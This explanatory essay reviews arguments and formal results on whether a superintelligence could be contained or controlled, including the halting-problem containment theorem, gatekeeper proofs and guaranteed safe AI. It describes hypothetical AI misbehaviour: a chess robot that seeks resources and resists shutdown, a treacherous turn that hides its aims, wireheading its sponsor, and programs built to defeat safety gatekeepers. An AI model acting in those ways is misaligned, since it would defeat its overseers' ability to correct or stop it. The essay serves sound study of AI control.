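# Informal arguments against controllable superintelligence and what formalizing them revealed

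## What are the informal arguments, and what does it mean to formalize one?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform the best humans in almost every field. It would be controllable if people could keep it within limits, correct it or stop it. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so writers have mostly argued about control in ordinary language, using analogies and thought experiments. Since about 2006, researchers have also tried to formalize these arguments, which means restating them with exact definitions and premises so that someone can prove or refute the conclusion. They have done this with arguments from both pessimists, who think control would fail, and optimists, who think it could work.

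The question of whether people could control intelligent machines is much older than the theorems about it. In a 1951 radio address, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Alan Turing allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass all human intellectual activity would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not argue either way about whether it would be docile.

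### What the pessimists claim

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that people cannot contain a smarter agent, where containing a program means preventing it from acting on the world whenever its action would do harm. His example was a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that seemed helpful to the jailers and incidentally led to freedom. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and examining their results before use. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be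 safe would leave the machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Later pessimists went further. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2002 experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that even an AI that only answers questions could manipulate its keepers, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 advice never to let an AI out of its box.

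Vinge's argument assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to explain where such wishes would come from. The example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot would try to acquire them, with no prior reason to care whom it hurt. This is the claim that a capable AI will seek power. The robot would also resist shutdown, because it couldn't play chess if it were switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very clever adults kept disputing it. The chess robot lacks corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct it or shut it down without resisting, deceiving or manipulating them.

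The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different goals would want the same means, such as survival and resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be. If that is right, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to have kind aims.

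Giving a machine a goal that people chose may not make it safer, because they may choose badly. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared automatic machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt after it makes a mountain of unsalable bottles. The factory optimized output, a measurable proxy for the owner's actual goal. Pessimists claim that a superintelligence would exploit any such mismatch. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it gives useful answers and earns money, but once it is clever enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

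Bostrom adds that such an AI might conceal the electrode plan until nobody could stop it. In this "treacherous turn", a weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to drop the pretence. So a superintelligence would hide its aims, and its makers would learn little from its good behaviour.

The last argument is that less intelligent minds cannot check a more intelligent one. In Wiener's mild version, people could in principle understand any machine they make, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. Yampolskiy's version is much stronger. It includes the claims, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), that people cannot precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's actions, even when they know its goals, and that for some of its decisions no explanation could be both fully accurate and comprehensible.

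### What the optimists claim

The simplest reply, from Turing, is to switch the machine off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report a more confident version from the debates of 2015, which holds that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs self-preservation into it. On this view, Omohundro assumes without justification that his robot would have a survival instinct like an animal's.

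Other optimists propose to prove the system safe before they run it, so that they won't need the switch. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, already has safety-critical uses such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that its techniques cover only highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not operate within those restrictions. An informal argument can't settle whether this objection holds in principle or only for current techniques.

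Another approach is to test the AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and release it only if it behaves well. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021), Bostrom objects that friendly and unfriendly systems alike have reason to behave well in the sandbox. But he also presents the reasons people might rely on testing. In his story leading up to the treacherous turn, they have years of data in which smarter systems were safer, and the alarmists have been wrong every time.

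The remaining two proposals are newer. One is to make the AI unsure of what people want, so that it treats someone trying to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something wrong. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the standard model of this. The other is to use AIs to check AIs. Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight, which means having a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. In debate, the best-known method, two AIs argue against each other and a human decides who won. Brcic and Yampolskiy call it interesting, though the rest of their survey mostly lists things that cannot be done.

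### What formalization adds

Most of these claims use the word "control" or a similar term, and people on opposite sides often mean different things by it. Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish four kinds. Under explicit control, the system carries out an order literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order first, and under aligned control, it also works out what the speaker intended. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the person in the long run. Yampolskiy had earlier offered a proof that AI is uncontrollable, but it covers only explicit control and relies on self-defeating orders such as "disobey this order", which no agent can obey. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. An army is also uncontrollable in this sense, which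 is not the sense that people who worry about superintelligence have in mind.

A second gain is a full list of premises. Bostrom's 2012 article defends two theses by name, and when the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) laid the argument out step by step, its author had to add a third that Bostrom had left implicit. A premise like that, which the informal argument never stated but which the proof cannot do without, is a hidden assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad has since taken instrumental convergence itself apart. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims where most readers see one:

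- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Each of the three claims is stronger than the one before. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if success were guaranteed, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. An argument that superintelligence would lead to disaster needs the third claim, and evidence for the first does not establish it. A reader therefore needs to check which of the three a theorem is about, including the one by Alexander Turner and colleagues that Thorstad goes on to examine.

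The third gain concerns the words "all" and "some", and it needs a little logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved, roughly, that no consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, if a computer could list them, is enough to prove or refute every arithmetical statement. Suppose that someone in 1990 had reasoned as follows. No method proves or refutes every statement; mathematicians have failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for 350 years; therefore nobody can prove it. Andrew Wiles proved it a few years later, and Gödel's theorem was untouched. Write $m$ for a method and $q$ for a question. Gödel's result has the form

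$$\forall m\ \exists q:\ m \text{ fails to settle } q,$$

and the bad argument needs

$$\exists q\ \forall m:\ m \text{ fails to settle } q,$$

with Fermat's theorem as the $q$. In the first formula each method may fail on a different question, and a question that defeats one method may be easy for another.

It is easy to make the same slip with computers. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows. A yes-or-no question about many possible inputs is decidable if a single program always finishes and gives the right answer for every input. For example, whether a whole number is even is decidable. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that this is undecidable, meaning that no single program gives the right answer in every case. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that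 prints the digit 7 and stops. A single case can never be undecidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about it, though it may be hard to prove which.

Even if no checker can be right about every possible program, it may still be possible to show that one particular program is harmless, and engineers choose which program they build. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues from general limits, including Gödel's theorem and the halting problem, that no containment strategy could guarantee that an AI will never act harmfully. That conclusion needs a further premise, that every superintelligence is one of the programs that cannot be shown to be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues do make an assumption about how complex a superintelligence must be, and how much their containment theorem proves depends on what that assumption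 implies. Haider's practical advice, to work on detecting and reducing risks instead of seeking certainty, is sensible with or without the theorem.

Results of this type are worst-case results. They establish that some case is bad, and leave open how common such cases are.

### The vocabulary of goals

Logic and computability theory are suited to formalizing claims about what overseers can know. Claims about what an AI would do, such as seek power or resist being switched off, require a way to describe goals and choices. Researchers have mostly borrowed one from economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward.

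A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and the agent is trained, or assumed, to maximize the total over time. Omohundro's chess robot shows why the choice of reward function matters. If its makers reward it according to an internal register that counts its wins, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep adding one to the register without playing chess.

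A utility function ranks whole outcomes by numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs each by its probability and prefers the option with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

Here $a$ is an option and $o$ runs over its possible outcomes. Say a chess program must choose between a solid opening, with a 40% chance of a win, 50% of a draw and 10% of a loss, and a sharp one, where those chances are 55%, 5% and 40%. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the solid opening has an expected utility of 0.65 and the sharp one 0.575, so the program chooses the solid one. If only wins count, the figures are 0.40 and 0.55, and the same program, with the same skill and beliefs about chess, chooses the sharp one.

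In these terms, "an AI will resist shutdown" becomes the checkable claim that, in a given decision problem, the option with the highest expected utility involves disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they built a model because the debate about off switches had relied largely on informal arguments, and they wanted to vary the set-up and see when the behaviour changed.

### How an informal claim can come out

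Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is the widest catalogue of formal results on the pessimists' side. Its main table has 44 entries, sorted by the source of the difficulty: the limits of proof, the many theories that fit any finite set of data, different inner workings that produce the same visible behaviour, conflicting aims, and the time or memory required. It marks eight entries as unproved, though one of these has a proved variant, and five more as having only a loose proof. Those five include the unpredictability of superhuman AI and the uncontrollability of AI. The entries with solid proofs are mostly older and more general, like Gödel's and Turing's theorems, though uncontainability is a notable exception. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that probabilistic guarantees are possible but 100% guarantees are not, so people have to decide how much assurance is enough.

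It helps to distinguish four outcomes, because a column for "proved" can't show how close a theorem comes to the claim people cared about.

A claim *held* if the proof needs only premises that the informal argument stated or that both sides would grant. It *held under narrower conditions* if the proof also needs a hidden assumption. Almost any real system would meet some of these conditions, and no real system would meet others, so the conditions matter more than the label. For example, in their entry for "uninterruptibility", the claim that people cannot switch off an intelligent agent, Brcic and Yampolskiy report that researchers have shown that interrupting the agent is impossible under some assumptions and possible under others.

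A claim *became trivial or dissolved* if its exact version is true of nearly everything, or if no exact version captures what people meant. Yampolskiy's proof about explicit control became trivial because it also covers humans. A claim was *reversed* if the formal model yields the opposite conclusion. In the off-switch game, for example, a robot that is unsure what a rational human wants does better by not disabling its off switch.

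## Is it proved that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

The containment theorem proves that no program can correctly judge every possible program in advance. The proof is short and sound, but applying it to a superintelligence takes further assumptions, and most of the dispute is about those. Drafts had circulated since at least 2016, but the press covered the theorem only after a journal published it in January 2021. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk complained that many popular accounts took the theorem to mean that no complex AI system can be free of unintended consequences.

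### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world $D$ as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain the machine, a control strategy must stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and let it act otherwise.

They split the strategy into two parts. $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ returns "true" if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans and "false" otherwise. $\text{Control}(R, D)$ blocks $R$ in the first case and runs it in the second. Control therefore works only if Harm does. Harm has to finish with the right answer for every $R$ and $D$, without letting $R$ hurt anyone in the meantime.

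Suppose someone has written such a Harm. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$, and build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs $T$ on $I$ and then harms humans. The contradiction follows in four steps.

1. Running $T$ on $I$ hurts nobody, because $T$ is a pure computation with no connection to the outside world.
2. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it gets to its second line, which happens exactly when $T$ halts on $I$.
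3. So $\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I))$ returns "true" exactly when $T$ halts on $I$.
4. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Nothing in these steps refers to intelligence. HaltHarm is a simple program that a beginner could write. The theorem identifies a difficulty in predicting what programs will do, whether or not they are intelligent. It doesn't formalize Vinge's argument that a much smarter prisoner would outwit its jailers.

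The result also depends heavily on the definition of "containable". A strategy that blocks every program prevents all harm, but it fails the definition, which requires the strategy to let harmless programs run. Harm also has to predict whether a program will cause harm. In HaltHarm the harmful act is a labelled instruction, so a monitor could contain the program by running it and stopping it at line two, without knowing whether $T$ halts. Monitoring is not a general solution, because real harm seldom comes as a labelled instruction, but the theorem does not rule it out.

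### Rice's theorem and an earlier attempt

The same trick works for almost anything a program might do. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single program can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Alfonseca and colleagues state this for any non-trivial property, which is too broad. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out, Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how its code is written. For example, it is easy to decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. This matters for safety because a program's form can sometimes guarantee its behaviour, as when a program has no means of issuing a harmful instruction.

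Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. But the theorem also implies, to use CSER's example, that no general procedure can tell whether a given program tests for prime numbers. Programmers still write prime-testing programs and can prove that they work.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had attempted a similar proof around 2006. It was meant to show that nobody could prove a powerful AI system "friendly", meaning that it would reliably do people no harm. According to Nintil's *On the Possible Futility of Friendly AI Research*, a 2016 blog post, the proof sketch turned out not to be solid. Legg's doctoral thesis does contain a related theorem, which establishes that very powerful prediction programs must be complex and that mathematical analysis cannot discover the most powerful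 ones, for reasons that go back to Gödel.

A commenter on the post reconstructed the probable error in drawing a conclusion about safety from that theorem. If nobody can prove that a system is powerful, nobody can prove that it is powerful and safe, but somebody might still prove that *if* it is powerful, it is safe. That would satisfy an engineer, since the system's power will be obvious once it is running.

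### Every program or one program

So far the theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume (their Assumption 2) that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can imitate any other from a description of it), that the state of the world includes every input such a machine could take, and that the superintelligence's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

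Assumption 2 is meant to answer the objection that people would only need to contain one machine. If a single program $R$ runs whatever computation the world presents to it, and does harm whenever that computation finishes, then no checker can correctly predict in all circumstances whether $R$ will do harm. But the assumption as written doesn't imply that a superintelligence would behave like this. A program that can simulate any machine need not make a harmful act depend on the outcome of the simulation. It could run any computation it received, print the result if there was one, and never perform the harmful operation, even if its programming language included an instruction for it.

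CSER's reply addresses the same gap. Engineers study particular programs, and researchers have proved that an entire operating system meets its specification. As for Assumption 2, engineers could build the AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. Even a very capable system has no reason to run programs at random, since it would choose ones that are likely to finish and help with the task. People with paper, a pencil and enough patience are universal machines too, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

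Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this when they objected to formal verification. They argue that a superintelligence would not fit the necessary restrictions, because its makers would write it in a language that can express any computation, give it powerful sensors and ask it to deal with the whole world.

That answer is weaker than the theorem it is meant to defend. A program can be verifiable even if it is written in a language that can express any computation, and people have verified an operating system. The point about the whole world is better. Nobody has a precise description of "harms humans" to verify a program against, and today's techniques are far from being able to verify a system that acts on epidemics or poverty. But this describes the current state of engineering, and the halting problem adds nothing to the argument. CSER is right about the logic, and concedes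 that AI systems may well remain unpredictable in practice, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example shows that a problem can be undecidable in general but solvable in a particular case. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, among all those with a given number of states, writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can recognize busy beavers in general. In 2020 nobody knew the answer for five states. The best candidate, found in 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival machines remained unresolved. In 2024, 35 years after the candidate was found, an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that it was a busy beaver.

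The claim that a superintelligence cannot be contained is therefore true in a narrower sense, where containing it means predicting harm without error before the program runs, never blocking anything harmless, and doing this for every program or for a machine that will run every program. Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their discussion. They note that people run billions of programs with no proof that opening a phone application won't launch a missile, and are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They write that computability theory cannot answer whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence.

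### Confirming harm and confirming safety

The people who build AI agents have not taken up CSER's suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary programs. Many agents write and run code all day. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an agent that writes small programs and submits them to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code whether each may run. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

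Write $B(p, t)$ for "program $p$ opens the safe within $t$ steps". Then

$$p \text{ is unsafe} \iff \exists t\ B(p,t), \qquad p \text{ is safe} \iff \forall t\ \neg B(p,t).$$

Anyone can check a claim that a program is unsafe by running it to the step at which it opens the safe, and every unsafe program eventually reaches that step. Safety is a claim about infinitely many steps, so no finite run can confirm it, though for some programs a proof from the code can. Pérez-Acle proves, with the same construction as HaltHarm, that any system of checkable evidence that passes every safe program also passes some unsafe one.

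This asymmetry is more useful to pessimists than the original theorem, because it describes a problem overseers would actually face. Since a violation can be confirmed only when it happens, confirmation helps only if the program is running in a sandbox or somebody can intercept the act. For some other rules, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. If a program must eventually answer every request, for example, an answer today is no evidence that it will answer tomorrow's request, and a request still waiting may yet be answered.

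One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture (1742) is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. No gatekeeper could therefore certify that the program would never open the safe, even though it is short and easy to read. A proof of the conjecture would be enough to certify it.

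Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any sound gatekeeper, a safe program that the gatekeeper fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never accept such a certificate, because the program would then find it and be unsafe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is harmless but uncertified. It only needs to be slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code.

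Real computers stop programs after a limited time. With a limit of $T$ steps, the question is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run any program for $T$ steps in a sandbox and observe the result. Reading the code instead cannot substantially shorten this check for every program. A programmer can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict: it opens the safe if the verdict was "safe", and does nothing if it was "unsafe". If the verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it within the limit, the verdict is wrong. An always-correct gatekeeper must therefore use the whole limit, up to a constant factor, on some programs. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the full run was right every time. The others, including one that simulated half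 the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

The same reasoning answers an objection engineers often raise, that the halting problem applies only to machines with infinite memory, while real machines have finite memory. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states. At 300 bits, that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a check that is possible in principle can still be infeasible in practice.

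The remaining option is to stop trying to judge every program. A gatekeeper can use a list, or a test for membership of one, that includes every program it must admit and none that breaks the rule. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. It admits programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. This approach can exclude many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's small models, a crude list of only the machines with no forbidden operation anywhere included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A better list would exclude fewer safe machines.

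This does avoid the impossibility result for containment, but only by dropping the half of the definition that protects harmless programs from being blocked. It doesn't show that any superintelligence would be on the list, though researchers working on guaranteed safe AI hope that one could be.

### How rare are the bad cases?

Pérez-Acle also measured how often bad cases come up in one population of programs. The experiment drew 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. The gatekeeper ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if nothing bad had happened.

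| Length of test | Share of unsafe programs wrongly passed, at 24 instructions |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps or more | none |

The 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample. Random programs that open the safe usually do so early, and at every program length the median unsafe program had opened it by step 6. The error of an 8-step test rose from zero for programs of 4 instructions to the 30.2% in the table, so any fixed test gets worse as programs get longer. But making the test moderately longer easily compensated for this.

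Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical. The programs that defeat a gatekeeper, such as one that does the opposite of the gatekeeper's verdict, are written for that purpose. Ordinary programs rarely have that structure.

An optimist may say that the theorem concerns only highly unusual programs. A pessimist may answer that a hostile superintelligence would write exactly such programs, and would know how the gatekeeper worked. That answer is fair, but it adds the premise that the system wants to get past the gatekeeper, which the theorem gives no reason to believe. The simulation also does not estimate anything about real AI systems, as Pérez-Acle states. Strings of up to 24 random instructions have little in common with a trained neural network, and a different population of programs would give different rates.

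### Machines that always halt

If the problem is that some programs may run for ever, developers could avoid building such programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint published as a journal article in 2025. They define an AI as aligned if a "judge function" would approve its output for every input, and they accept that no program can decide this for an arbitrary AI. They argue that developers should instead build systems from components they have already proved to behave well, using operations that preserve this behaviour.

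An ordinary neural network already meets the halting requirement, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. Since its input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, someone could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and check every output with the judge function. The question is therefore decidable, but it is intractable because even a message of 125 characters has 1,000 bits, and so about $10^{301}$ possible versions.

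Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A judge function checks the network's output, and if the output fails the check, the system replaces it with a harmless substitute. Everything the system releases then satisfies the judge function by construction, and no one needs to predict what the network will do. The design is sensible and the theorem is true, but the judge function must recognize every bad output and always finish running. Writing it would amount to putting human values into code, a problem the proposal sets aside.

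The guarantee is also easy to lose. A language model that produces one piece of text always halts if it has a step limit. But if the model runs in a loop, where it acts, looks at the result and acts again, the whole system may run forever, and the judge function has only approved single outputs. A series of individually acceptable actions could be harmful together. Melo and colleagues would limit the loop as well, which makes the combined system decidable again as long as the system can't alter the limit. They note that halting does not make an AI aligned, but only makes it possible to decide whether it is. Even then, by Pérez-Acle's theorem about time limits, an always-correct answer takes about as long as the run itself for some programs.

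### The order "Disobey!"

Two further cases for impossibility rely on much less. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that no version of human control over AI is achievable, starting with his proof about explicit control, which turned out to cover humans as well. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same proof. The argument is that an AI that carries out orders literally will violate an order to disobey whether it obeys or disobeys, so it is out of control either way.

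The argument is inspired by Gödel's proof and the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), but it is much closer to the Liar. Gödel constructed a definite statement about numbers. Pérez-Acle's contrary program has a definite length and either opens the safe or doesn't, so a checker can be wrong about it. But "Disobey!" describes no action, so the AI hasn't failed to do anything in particular. An overseer loses nothing by being unable to give that order. "Stop" involves no paradox, and an AI that carried out every order with definite content would be as obedient as anyone could ask.

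An AI that followed orders precisely would not be completely safe. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) calls this kind of control undesirable, partly because orders can be ambiguous or paradoxical. The proof therefore rules out a form of control that Yampolskiy does not recommend.

The 2022 article also focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because whoever solved that case could handle the simpler ones. This is right, but the simpler cases might still be easy even if the hardest were impossible. Yampolskiy grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. The article also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which one counterexample would refute.

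### "The Alignment Trap"

The other argument, from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), looks far more technical. The paper presents five "pillars of impossibility", two of which bear on containment. One is that the set of safe policies has measure zero. Measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line on a sheet of paper has zero area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it exactly. If safe neural networks were like that line, training would never find one.

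Yao assigns a safety margin $M(w)$ to each setting of a network's weights, the numbers that define it, and calls the network safe if its margin is at least $\varepsilon$. Yao says that the margin changes continuously with the weights, but then argues that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's weights can push the margin below $\varepsilon$. If the required margin is 1 and a network has 1.2, a small enough change might lower it only to 1.19, so the network and all its near neighbours are safe. These networks fill a region with positive volume, so the proof fails. It fails even for a network whose margin is exactly 1, because finding one unsafe neighbour at every distance does not show that the unsafe neighbours take up any fixed share of the space.

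In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen threshold of 1%. A set of measure zero would have been expected to yield none. The experiment defines safety differently from the proof, but under either definition, the rarity of safe policies does not imply that none exist. Rarity among random policies is also weak evidence about what training can find. Hardly any random setting of a network's weights lets it translate French, but training still finds settings that do.

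Another of Yao's calculations makes safe policies rarer still. There are $2^{2^m}$ policies that assign a yes or a no to every input of $m$ bits, and if only one of them is safe, the safe fraction at $m = 10$ is about $10^{-308}$. This result depends entirely on the assumption that only one policy is safe. If safety fixed the answer on three dangerous inputs and left the rest free, one policy in eight would be safe.

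The claim about checking is better. Yao argues that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a counterexample can be confirmed quickly. The proof converts a logical formula with $m$ variables into a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every input, and no known method decides this quickly for all formulas.

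That much is correct, but it is another worst-case result. Yao extends it to cases where people would tolerate a small error rate, but the proof only covers rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of variables in the formula. Yao says that society will demand an error rate of about one in a billion, or roughly $2^{-30}$. The proof doesn't cover that rate for formulas with more than 30 variables. For formulas with fewer, a computer can try every input, since there are at most about a billion. So the proof doesn't apply to the case Yao wants it for. When people will accept an error rate well above $2^{-m}$, random testing is a usable alternative. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, provided the tests resemble the situations the system will meet.

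Yao answers the general objection about worst cases by arguing that advanced AI makes them normal, because a powerful optimizer with the wrong aims will search for the inputs on which safety fails. But if an unsafe input is too hard for a verifier to find, it is just as hard for an AI with similar computing power to find by searching. The AI has an advantage only if it already knows the unsafe input, for instance because it planted it, and complexity theory has no bearing on whether an AI would want to do that.

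## Could a superintelligence be proved safe, and could we trust the proof?

None of these results rules out designing one particular system and proving it safe, and some optimists want to base control on such proofs. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so a cheap, simple device could check the work of a far more capable system. Omohundro also made the argument that a chess robot would grab resources and resist shutdown, so he has supplied a leading argument to each side.

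Tegmark and Omohundro propose letting AI discover useful algorithms but running them only as proof-carrying code, software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. Secure hardware would run nothing else. A drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesizer would not start, without a proof of safety. They expect that most of this code would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They call the plan the only path to guaranteed control.

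Yampolskiy had taken the opposite position in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that even if somebody built a safe system, nobody could prove it was safe. He supported this largely with expert intuition. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for example, thought a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories.

### What a guarantee needs

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, spelled out what such a proof would have to contain. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe AI, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

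- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper needed no world model, because opening the safe was an operation inside the program. The specification "hurts nobody" does require one, because it concerns what happens after the output leaves the computer. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would cover the weather, other road users and the car's own components. Dalrymple and colleagues would add monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup system if they don't.

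Each part can be more or less rigorous. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a strong guarantee only at levels 8 to 10. Their scale for specifications runs from no specification to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

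$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this comes to 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The proof takes $\varepsilon$ as given, but $\varepsilon$ is an estimate about the world.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. One of Dickson's examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one estimate Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk of failure on a Mars mission.

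The DNA synthesizer is a harder case. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed starting data, and a multi-year Google project had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

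Dickson also asks how the owner of a synthesizer could know that it is the machine described in the proof, with no defective parts and no back doors. Knowing this would take thorough, repeated physical inspection, so the proof would lose much of its appeal as something anyone can check.

Some defenders replied that Dickson had overstated the claim. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. A commenter on the post added that building a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, the example Dalrymple and colleagues give, does not require simulating a body. Both points are fair defences of the 2024 paper. But Dickson's objection does apply to what Tegmark and Omohundro had described, which was design software that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans".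 A synthesizer that blocks only known pathogens would also give little protection against a superintelligence that invents a new one.

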